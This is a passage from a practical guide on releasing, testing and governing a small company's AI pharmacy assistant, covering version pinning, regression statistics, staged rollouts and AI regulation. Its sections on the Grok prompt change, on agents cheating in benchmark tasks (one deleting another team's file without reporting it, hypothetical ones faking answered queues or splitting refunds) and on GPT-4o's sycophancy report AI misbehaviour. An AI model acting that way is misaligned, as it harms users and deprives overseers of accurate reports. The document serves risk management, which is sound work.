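A release record is only useful if it matches what is running. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

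xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or how it got past the review. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

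Publishing Grok's prompts did not fully solve the problem. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this instruction was missing from the published prompt history, which xAI was updating by hand. He suggested having the software publish each prompt automatically when it went live.

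A company of eight can do the same for its own records. The program that deploys a release should write the record itself, and should not run until a second employee has approved the change. Another program can calculate the hash of the live prompt every ten minutes and alert someone if it differs from the recorded hash. That check would catch a 3 a.m. edit even if the person who made it had bypassed the review.

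Only the developer can keep this record. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, notes that Anthropic logs changes to the published prompts of its own chatbot, but that those updates don't apply to its API. Companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts.

### Why a new base model is a safety change

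Suppliers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. One always refers to the newest version, so the product can change without the developer doing anything. The other includes a date or version number and always refers to the same version. Using the second kind is called version pinning, and it should be the default for a product that talks to customers about medicines.

An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the model version it runs on. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had announced in September, as does the French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans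 les tâches quotidiennes*.

In one of the test runs, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An agent in the pharmacy told to clear the queue of medicine questions might mark them as answered without answering them, or it might split a large refund in two so that each half stays under the limit.

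The rates don't predict how often the pharmacy assistant would cheat, because it has different tasks and much more limited tools. They are also rough estimates, as Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that the 4.1% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A gap between 4% and 8% might be due to chance, though one between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large for that.

A developer can't avoid the problem by always using the newest model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation and month as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not only on how capable a model is. AISI's evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates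 as minimums because the automatic monitor may have missed some cheating.

Model rankings also depend on the hazard. In Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A company that wants to switch models to save money has to test the new one against its own rules.

### When the supplier retires a version

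Pinning delays a change of model but can't prevent it. Suppliers retire old versions, and requests for a retired version then fail or, in some services, go to a newer one. Notice periods vary. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models.

New versions can arrive much faster than a small company can test them. *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. The company of eight could test one candidate every quarter instead of trying every release. It could also put the retirement date of its current version in two people's calendars as soon as the supplier announces it.

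When a supplier retires a model version, the company also loses the ability to return to any release that runs on it. If release 47 runs on a version that the supplier switches off in March, the company cannot return to that release in April, even if it kept all the files. Before the version is retired, the company needs a second release that has passed the tests on a model that will be available for longer, ideally from another supplier. It also needs a fallback for when neither release works, such as a plain menu with order tracking and the pharmacy's phone number. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends such alternative pathways for critical functions.

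A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids forced retirement.

A pinned model version can still change in behaviour, because the supplier may change its filters or the software that runs the model. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. A developer can check for such changes by running the same 50 test messages every morning. If the results shift and the developer hasn't released anything new, the cause is probably on the supplier's side.

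### What ten changed results can show

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that the company runs before and after a change to see what has got worse. Suppose the company tries a new base model as release 48. Of the 200 cases, 8 that used to pass now fail and 2 that used to fail now pass, so the pass count falls from 190 to 184.

The other 190 cases came out the same both times, so they don't help to show which release is better. If the two releases were equally good, each of the ten changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like ten tosses of a coin. The chance of two or fewer heads in ten tosses is (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives:

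p = 2 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

A result at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine even if nothing had got worse, according to an exact McNemar test for paired results.

The best estimate is that the failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points in release 48, with a 95% interval from about zero to 6. The test set is too small to settle whether the rise is real, so a p-value of 0.11, though above the usual limit of 0.05, does not show that the release is safe. If 400 cases had produced the same proportions, with 16 newly failing and 4 newly fixed, p would be about 0.01. A set of 400 would detect a real change of this size about three times in four.

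Someone should also read the eight new failures, which takes ten minutes. If six were about delivery times and two about opening hours, that would suggest a fault in how the new model uses order records, and the company could write 50 new test cases to check.

### Repeated runs

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so some test results change even when the release doesn't. Suppose 20 of the 200 cases are borderline and the assistant passes each of them half the time. Running release 47 twice would produce, on average, five newly failing cases and five newly fixed ones, which is as many changed results as in the comparison between releases 47 and 48. The company should therefore compare the old release with itself first, to learn how many results normally change. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but usually doesn't remove it.

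It can then run every case ten times on each release. That takes 4,000 replies, less than half of the assistant's daily traffic. If a case fails in none of the ten runs on the old release but six of ten on the new one, the employee can run it another 20 times to check the difference. Repeated runs measure these 200 cases more precisely, but they don't test questions outside the set.

### Rules that no release may break

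The paired test treats all failures alike. If one of the eight new failures is a stated dose and the other seven are clumsy apologies, the p-value is irrelevant, because the company shouldn't release a version that states doses. It can write down a few rules for which a single failure stops the release:

- no reply to a customer states a dose
- no reply contains another customer's personal data
- no refund proposal exceeds the price of the item
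- every reply to a hint of self-harm includes the crisis line number
- every reply to a described emergency includes the emergency number

If a release passes all 300 tests of such a rule, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/n rule. But a release that breaks the rule only once in 1,000 replies has a 26% chance of failing at least one of those tests. Under a deadline, someone will be tempted to dismiss the failure as bad luck and run the tests again.

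A release with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, and a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the company should change something before it tests again, and the release record should list every attempt.

The company should test the filtered output that reaches the customer, but it should also count what the filter blocked. Suppose the filter blocked 2 doses in tests of release 47 and 40 doses in tests of release 48. Both releases pass, but release 48 relies on the filter 20 times as much, and the filter will miss some doses in live use.

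### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

A release can pass every test and still be unsafe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

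OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small releases make the cause of a problem easier to find, but a company also has to test the exact combination of changes it will release.

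The update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's behaviour specification discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

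The pharmacy could repeat this mistake if it chose between two releases by counting complaints from its "report this answer" button. Customers rarely report a wrong answer that pleased them, so the company might well pick the release that gives medical advice.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A quick patch followed by a full rollback is a good pattern for a small developer too, although the patch is an untested change and needs its own release number.

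OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early phase for users who want to give feedback. It also admitted that its release notes had too little information about the changes. A company of eight can't match most of this, but it can have a client's pharmacist chat with each new base model for an hour and let them veto the release.

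### Releasing in stages and going back

A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. The company can first run release 48 on copies of real messages, without sending its replies or letting its tool calls change anything. It can then give the release to 5% of customers for three days, to 25% for a week, and finally to everyone. The software should assign releases by customer rather than by message, because otherwise one conversation could switch between two models.

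Suppose release 48 adds a serious fault to one reply in 1,000. With 5% of traffic, the release handles 500 messages a day, and the chance that the fault appears at least once in three days is 78%. On average, one or two customers would encounter it in that time, compared with 30 if everyone had moved to the new release at once. Someone has to notice the fault, so the company could have a person read every medicine conversation on the new release during the first stage. These make up 3% to 6% of messages, or 15 to 30 a day.

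Stopping a release is much easier if the team has agreed on the conditions in advance. For example, the company could return to the previous version if the assistant states a dose, if refunds per hour double, or if the share of conversations passed to a pharmacist falls by a third. Anyone on duty should be able to make this change alone, because an employee who has to find a manager on a Saturday night will probably wait to see whether the problem goes away.

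Returning to an earlier release is called rollback, and for a small product it can take a single command. Rollback can fail because of an expired password, for example, or a database that the new release has altered, so the company should practise it once a month and time it.

Some effects of a faulty release remain after the previous one is restored. The bank has already paid the wrong refunds, and customers have read the wrong answers. Errors can also remain in open conversations. If release 48 wrongly gave the returns period as 14 days, release 47 receives that statement as part of the conversation and may repeat it. The software should restart those conversations, and an employee should use the log to find the customers who need a correction.

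### Tessa and changes that nobody announces

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after people reported that it had recommended cutting calories and losing weight. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Researchers had designed Tessa to choose from replies that people had written in advance, and tested it in a trial with 700 women.

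Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Its founder told NPR the charity's contract allowed the change. The charity's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change and it would not have approved it. Either way, the trial had tested the chatbot without this feature.

The eight-person company could be on either side of such a dispute, because its supplier can change the base model and the company can change the assistant that 40 pharmacies rely on. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks developers to tell downstream organisations about changes to a model or system, and advises customers to specify in their contracts when a supplier must update its information.

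Forty pharmacies won't read a notice for every corrected document, so the contract could require two weeks' notice only for a new base model, a new tool or a change to the rules on medicines. It could also let pharmacies stay on the old release for a month, if the supplier still offers the model it runs on. A list on a web page is enough for other changes.

### Formal tools

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies work on responsible AI. Companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but these often don't fit particular products or daily work. A small team should therefore ask how it would use each document before writing it.

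A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and suppliers now publish cards for many models, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Reading the card takes about half an hour and is worth doing before testing a new base model. A company that fine-tunes a model and gives it to others has good reason to write its own card, but the pharmacies would get more use from a page about the assistant as a whole.

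An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and software, with their versions, origins and licences. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. The release record already contains much of this information, so a renter with one product gains little from converting it. Converting it becomes worthwhile when a large client asks for a bill of materials, or when the company uses too many open components to quickly identify which releases contain a newly discovered flaw.

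Model signing lets users detect changes to downloaded weights. The maker hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the files are unchanged. A valid signature shows who signed the files, but the model could still behave badly. A company can't check a rented model this way because it never receives the weights. The company of eight also runs a downloaded filter model, though, and should spend a few minutes verifying its signature, or at least comparing its hash with the one the maker published.

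Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The pharmacy assistant is probably not high-risk, so its 90-day limit on message text doesn't conflict with this rule. A company that sells software for screening job applicants should build in logging from the start, because it can't recreate missing logs later.

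Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system needs a new assessment. A company takes on the legal duties of a provider if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as a client might by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. A developer that rents its base model can't plan in detail for a replacement that doesn't exist yet, but it can describe in advance how it will test and approve one.

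The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure built on that idea. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Submitting a plan is worthwhile only for a company whose product the FDA regulates as a device.

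The pharmacy company can use the same structure for a one-page plan. A corrected document needs the automatic tests and one approval. A new base model also needs repeated runs, an hour of conversation with a pharmacist and a staged release. The plan does not cover letting the assistant answer medicine questions itself. Whatever the test results, the company and its pharmacies would first have to reconsider whether the product should do that.

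## What do standards bodies and laws ask of a small company?

The eight-person company wrote its one-page change plan for its own use, and no outsider has to approve it. But a pharmacy chain considering buying the assistant may ask which standard the company follows, and a regulator may ask whether it obeys the law.

Voluntary guidance is advice, usually from a government agency. A company can choose which parts to follow, and it won't receive a certificate or a fine either way. A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a company that passes the audit gets a certificate to show its clients. A law applies even to a company that doesn't know about it, and breaking it can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an order to take the product off the market.

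Guidance can also have legal consequences. If the company signs a contract with a pharmacy that promises to follow a voluntary framework, the pharmacy can sue if the company doesn't follow it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company may avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognised framework. In the European Union, authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching official standard, called a harmonised standard.

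### NIST's framework and its list of actions

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. Its four functions are govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system could cause harm), measure and manage. These contain 72 outcomes, such as having a way to inventory AI systems. The company decides how to achieve each outcome.

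NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, is more specific. It describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, which cover all four practices.

| Practice | What NIST suggests | What the company of eight could show |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Acceptable use policies with "criteria for the kinds of queries GAI applications should refuse to respond to" | The rule on medical advice |
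| Output filtering | Content filters, which "can be rule-based or leverage additional machine learning models" | The three-layer check on replies |
| Human review | People who review content, including "where AI models are demonstrated to perform poorly" | The pharmacists' queue |
| Recording changes | An inventory that includes "versions of underlying models" | The release record |

The wording is so loose that a company with a list of ten swear words and a company with three layers of filtering and monthly tests could both say they have a content filter. NIST gives no target detection rate or false positive rate.

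Some of the other actions take little effort and are easy to overlook. NIST suggests recording near-misses as well as errors, so the company would count the doses that its filter blocked. It also suggests agreeing in advance on when to switch a system off and testing fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand. It recommends that supplier contracts state clearly who is responsible for incidents and for changes to the system over time.

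Other actions assume a larger organisation. For example, NIST asks that structured feedback exercises, such as organised attempts to break the system, be run by people who have not worked directly on developing the model. In a team of eight, nearly everyone has worked on the product, so the company would have to borrow a tester from a client pharmacy.

At two hours each, 200 actions would take one employee ten weeks. NIST says not every action applies to every organisation, but it doesn't mark which ones a small company should start with. Such a company can quickly skip many of the actions, including those about chemical weapons or the origin of training data that only its supplier has seen.

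NIST is revising the framework. According to the online edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the four practices depends on those references, so a small company has little reason to wait for the new version.

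Two NIST drafts from the summer of 2026 may be more useful to small developers. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The other draft is a set of templates for the documentation that companies publish about their AI. The company of eight could adapt one of the templates for the page about the assistant that it gives each pharmacy.

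### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how well a product performs. A company has to decide which of its AI systems the standard covers, assess their risks and their effects on people, set objectives, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong.

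An annex lists 38 controls, including an AI policy, event logs and processes for responsible use. The company selects the controls that apply to it and explains why it left out the others. The company of eight could use its behaviour specification, test results and release records as evidence that it meets several of the controls.

The company might still get a certificate if its dose filter missed 40% of harmful replies, as long as it had measured the miss rate, explained why it accepted the remaining risk and planned improvements. A pharmacy that wants to know whether the filter works should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

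A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. As an invented example, if an auditor charged €1,200 a day and needed six days for the first audit and two for each of the next two, the bill would be €12,000. The employees' own time would probably cost more, and they would spend most of it writing down how the company makes decisions and keeping those documents up to date.

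ISO publishes a practical guide to ISO/IEC 42001 for small and medium-sized firms. The guide can help a company understand the requirements, but an auditor still checks the company against the standard itself. Certification doesn't create a presumption that the company complies with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

### AIUC-1, a private standard for agents

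AIUC-1 covers AI agents and focuses more directly on the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification includes a review of the company's policies and technical tests of the agent, which are repeated at least every quarter. The pharmacy assistant would probably count as an agent because it looks up orders and proposes refunds.

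AIUC profits from the standard because it also sells insurance for AI agents, and the auditors profit from the audits. A certifier paid by the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient. Insurance should counter that, since whoever pays the claims loses money when certified agents fail. The strength of this effect depends on who bears the losses, and the scheme is too new to have much claims history.

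For a company with 40 small clients, either certificate is hard to justify until a client asks for one. A large pharmacy chain might accept a certificate in place of a long security questionnaire, which would make getting one easier to justify.

### Documents written with smaller organisations in mind

Canada has a standard for organisations that typically have fewer than 500 employees. *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (Standards Council of Canada, 2024), numbered CAN/DGSI 101:2025, sets minimum requirements for building ethics into the design and use of AI. It is meant to help these organisations align with international and Canadian guidance, including NIST's framework and the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions.

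The standard covers only AI that uses machine learning for automated decisions, including generative AI. This probably includes a proposed refund, but may not include an answer about opening hours. The standard applies to tools an organisation develops itself and to tools from other companies that it deploys for internal use, so it seems to fit the company of eight, which built the assistant, better than a pharmacy that bought it to serve customers.

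Australia's guidance is the easiest of these documents to start with. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre publishes a ten-page version for organisations starting to use AI, and a longer implementation guide. The short version's six practices cover accountability, the effects of AI on people, risk management, openness about the use of AI, testing and monitoring, and human control.

The six practices contain 30 actions. The centre marks 13 of them as the place to start and tells organisations they don't need to do everything at once. It also provides templates for an AI policy and an AI register. In a company of eight, the "senior leader" who owns AI governance will probably be a founder.

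An AI register lists every AI system that an organisation uses, whether built in-house or bought, and describes how each is used. The company of eight might list the assistant, the filter model, its coding agent, a program that takes meeting notes, and the AI features in its accounting software. The last three are easy to forget because they aren't part of the product, but a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, and a note-taking program may record a conversation about a customer's medicines. The register complements the release record, which contains the exact versions but covers only the assistant.

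The short version has no action on output filters. Its closest advice is to test whether safety and policy controls hold when someone deliberately tries to bypass them. It is clearer about human control and calls for points at which a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system. It also advises buyers to request proof that a supplier has tested its product. An Australian pharmacy that followed this advice would ask the company for its test results, including the number of tests.

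Singapore's Starter Kit, which IMDA published in January 2026, is a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models, written for the people who run the tests. It covers risks such as inaccuracy, harmful content and leaks of sensitive data, and explains how to choose test cases, set a pass mark and investigate failures, including filter failures. A company could follow it without assigning anyone to approve actions such as refunds, so IMDA's separate framework for AI agents is the better source on human approval.

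### What the EU's AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act applies to companies outside the European Union if they sell an AI system there or if people there use its output. A British company with one client pharmacy in Ireland would therefore have to comply. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires companies to be open about certain other systems. Separate rules apply to the makers of general-purpose models.

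The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for both groups of high-risk AI systems. The first group is listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, mainly where a failure of the AI could endanger people. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

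| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on generating intimate imagery and child abuse material; machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems sold before August 2026 |
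| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows additions to the Act in green and deletions in red. This is much easier for a small company without a lawyer to follow than the amending regulation, which mostly consists of instructions to replace one paragraph with another.

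The transparency rules already apply to the pharmacy assistant. As its provider, the company of eight has to design the assistant so that customers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. A line at the start of the chat is enough. The marking rule is harder for a small company to meet because it covers generated text as well as images, though only where marking is technically feasible. The company should ask its supplier whether the base model's output already contains a mark, and check whether its own software removes it.

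The assistant could become high-risk if the company let it tell customers what to do about a missed tablet. Software that gives advice on treatment can count as a medical device in the EU, and many such devices need an outside assessment. The company might then have to meet both the rules for medical devices and those for high-risk AI. Which rules apply depends partly on what a maker says its product is for, so the company should check its marketing as well as its system prompt.

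### What small and mid-sized firms are spared

EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The amended Act also gives some relief to small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown those limits. ACT describes them as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million.

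Most of the relief is for companies that make high-risk systems. For example, a company of five that sells software for ranking job applicants can provide its technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside assessors have to accept. The European Commission must create this form but has no deadline for doing so.

Makers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and handling complaints. These procedures can be proportionate to the company's size. SMEs may also meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, which the Act previously allowed only the smallest firms to do.

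An SME can't use the simplified option if it has "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A larger company that owns 25% or more of a startup usually counts as a partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. Founders should check this before selling a stake to a big customer.

The amended Act also allows the EU's AI Office to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision, and gives smaller firms priority. But this sandbox is only for systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that rents its base model from an unrelated supplier would have to apply to a national sandbox instead. Every member state must have one running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027.

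Size makes the clearest difference in fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. An SME with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 instead of €15 million. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%, so its maximum would be €70,000. Small mid-caps now get the lower limit for most breaches, but not for banned practices.

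The duty on AI literacy is also softer for all providers and deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. For the company of eight, spending an hour each month reviewing the filter's mistakes would be a sensible measure.

### What they are not spared

The bans and the transparency rules apply to companies of every size. A two-person startup with an image generator needs reasonable and adequate safeguards against the forbidden imagery if its system could foreseeably produce it. The European Union gives content filtering, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples. It considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A small company would therefore need test results to defend its choice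 of filter.

High-risk systems made by small firms must meet the same safety requirements as everyone else's, including those on logging and human oversight. A company that uses simplified procedures must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply.

Small companies that supply parts to others also have duties. If the company of eight sold its order-lookup tool to the maker of a high-risk system, the two would need a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the maker requires. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

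If a client gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, the client takes on a provider's duties and the original developer has to help it meet them, including by supplying documentation and explaining known failures. The developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The company of eight can do that with one sentence in its contracts and usage policy.

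A high-risk system already on sale before the relevant deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the five-person recruitment company starts selling its software in November 2027, it could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays essentially the same. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by 2 August 2030.

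A company that relies on this exemption needs good records to show what has changed. Replacing the base model could well count as a significant change, and a supplier may retire a model at a few months' notice. A company that rents its model therefore can't count on the exemption lasting long.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for small companies. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. The pharmacy assistant should therefore be exempt, but it could lose the exemption if the company added a friendly companion that remembered customers and asked about their week. A product like Yara would probably have been covered.

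The operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. The operator must also publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users it knows are minors.

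Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. If 300 users each won a claim for one violation, the company would owe at least $300,000 plus legal fees. Unlike the EU's maximum fines, these damages aren't lower for companies with less turnover, so this law could be a greater financial threat to a tiny company.

The pharmacy assistant already needs a prepared reply for users who hint at suicide and a person to take over the conversation. Even if the company is exempt from the protocol requirement, publishing this procedure would let customers and outside experts point out gaps.

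### The dispute over the cost of the EU's rules

ACT, whose sponsors include Apple, welcomes the relief for smaller firms but argues that a later deadline doesn't reduce the cost of compliance. It cites Commission impact assessments that put this cost at hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. Even €200,000 would be a fifth of a €1 million annual turnover.

ACT also says that there are too few bodies to assess all the high-risk systems that need an outside check. It says it asked for practical tools but mostly got changes to the legal text. The timetable supports this second complaint, since the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring a high-risk system after release, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

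The cost estimate probably overstates what the law adds, because a careful maker of recruitment software would pay for some of the testing and logging anyway. But if compliance costs €200,000 and the maximum fine is €30,000, a cynical founder might choose to risk the fine. The power to order a product off the market is a much stronger incentive to comply for a company with only one product.

Civil society groups object that the changes weaken protection. In November 2025, more than 100 organisations, including the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), warned that the EU's wider package of digital reforms would roll back people's rights. Not all of their letter applies to the final text, because it also covered data protection and was written before the Commission formally proposed the changes and Parliament and the member states amended them.

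The European Union says the changes simplify the rules without reducing protection, and blames the delay on late standards and national authorities that weren't ready. The final law also added the ban on intimate imagery. Providers who conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it in a public database, but they have to give less information.

The critics nevertheless have a good case on timing, because job applicants and borrowers have to wait 16 months longer for the high-risk protections, and the exemption for existing systems rewards companies that start selling before the deadline. ACT is also right that waiting doesn't make the work cheaper. The public therefore loses some protection, while small developers mainly gain time, which will help them only if the Commission publishes its forms and guidelines early enough.

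### The documents and the four practices

These documents differ most on filtering. NIST suggests filters, Singapore explains how to test them, and EU law mentions them as a safeguard against forbidden images, but none sets a minimum detection rate for a product like the assistant.

| Document | Prohibited uses | Output filtering | Human decisions | Recording changes | The pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
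| NIST's Generative AI Profile (guidance) | Use policies and criteria for refusals | Suggests filters | Suggests human review where appropriate | Inventory and version control | Can follow the actions that fit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (certifiable) | AI policy and intended uses | No required filter | Depends on the risks the company finds | Event logs and planned changes | Optional, unless a client requires it |
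| AIUC-1 (private certification) | Safety requirements for agents | Tests for harmful outputs | Part of accountability and safety | Part of accountability | Optional; probably counts as an agent |
| CAN/DGSI 101:2025 (standard) | Ethics in design and use | Outside its stated focus | Automated decisions are its subject | Outside its stated focus | Refund proposals probably fall within its scope |
| Australia's six practices (guidance) | AI policy and risk screening | No specific action | Oversight that matches the stakes | AI register and rollback | Can begin with the 13 starting actions |
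| Singapore's Starter Kit (guidance) | Tests for harmful and off-topic answers | Tests and ways to investigate failures | Left to a separate framework | Test results | Fits closely, as an application built on a language model |
| EU AI Act (law) | Article 5 bans | A possible safeguard against forbidden imagery | Article 14, for high-risk systems | Article 12, for high-risk systems | Bans, transparency and AI literacy apply; probably not high-risk |
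| California's Senate Bill 243 (law) | Suicide and self-harm content; sexual images for minors | Leaves the method to the operator | Referral to crisis services | Yearly reports from July 2027 | Exempt while used only for customer service |

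## What do small companies do now, and what should they do first?

Most companies that use AI have adopted some safety practices, but far fewer have adopted those that catch mistakes after launch. There is little evidence about very small developers. Australia's main survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and most surveys combine companies that build AI products with companies that only use them.

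### What the surveys found

The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, reports on a survey of 413 executives. On average, 78% agreed with a given statement about their AI systems, such as that they were designed to be safe, but only 29% had adopted the practice that the researchers matched with it. The choice of practices explains some of this gap. For privacy, the researchers chose reporting security vulnerabilities, and a company that had found none would have had nothing to report.

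Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers 418 decision-makers. About 37% of their organisations had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, 35% used version control, 34% tested their systems regularly, and 25% had clearly designated who was accountable for the responsible use of AI. Only 21% had checked a supplier's performance claims, although over two thirds used systems built by other companies.

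The 97 firms with 20 to 99 employees had adopted 13 of 45 practices on average, compared with 16 in organisations with 1,000 or more. The smaller firms scored 40 out of 100 on the index and the larger organisations scored 47. These scores are hard to interpret because a planned practice earns half the points of an adopted one, so a company that planned all 45 practices and had adopted none would score 50, above the average of 43. The smaller firms did no worse on human intervention, which 39% of them had arranged for.

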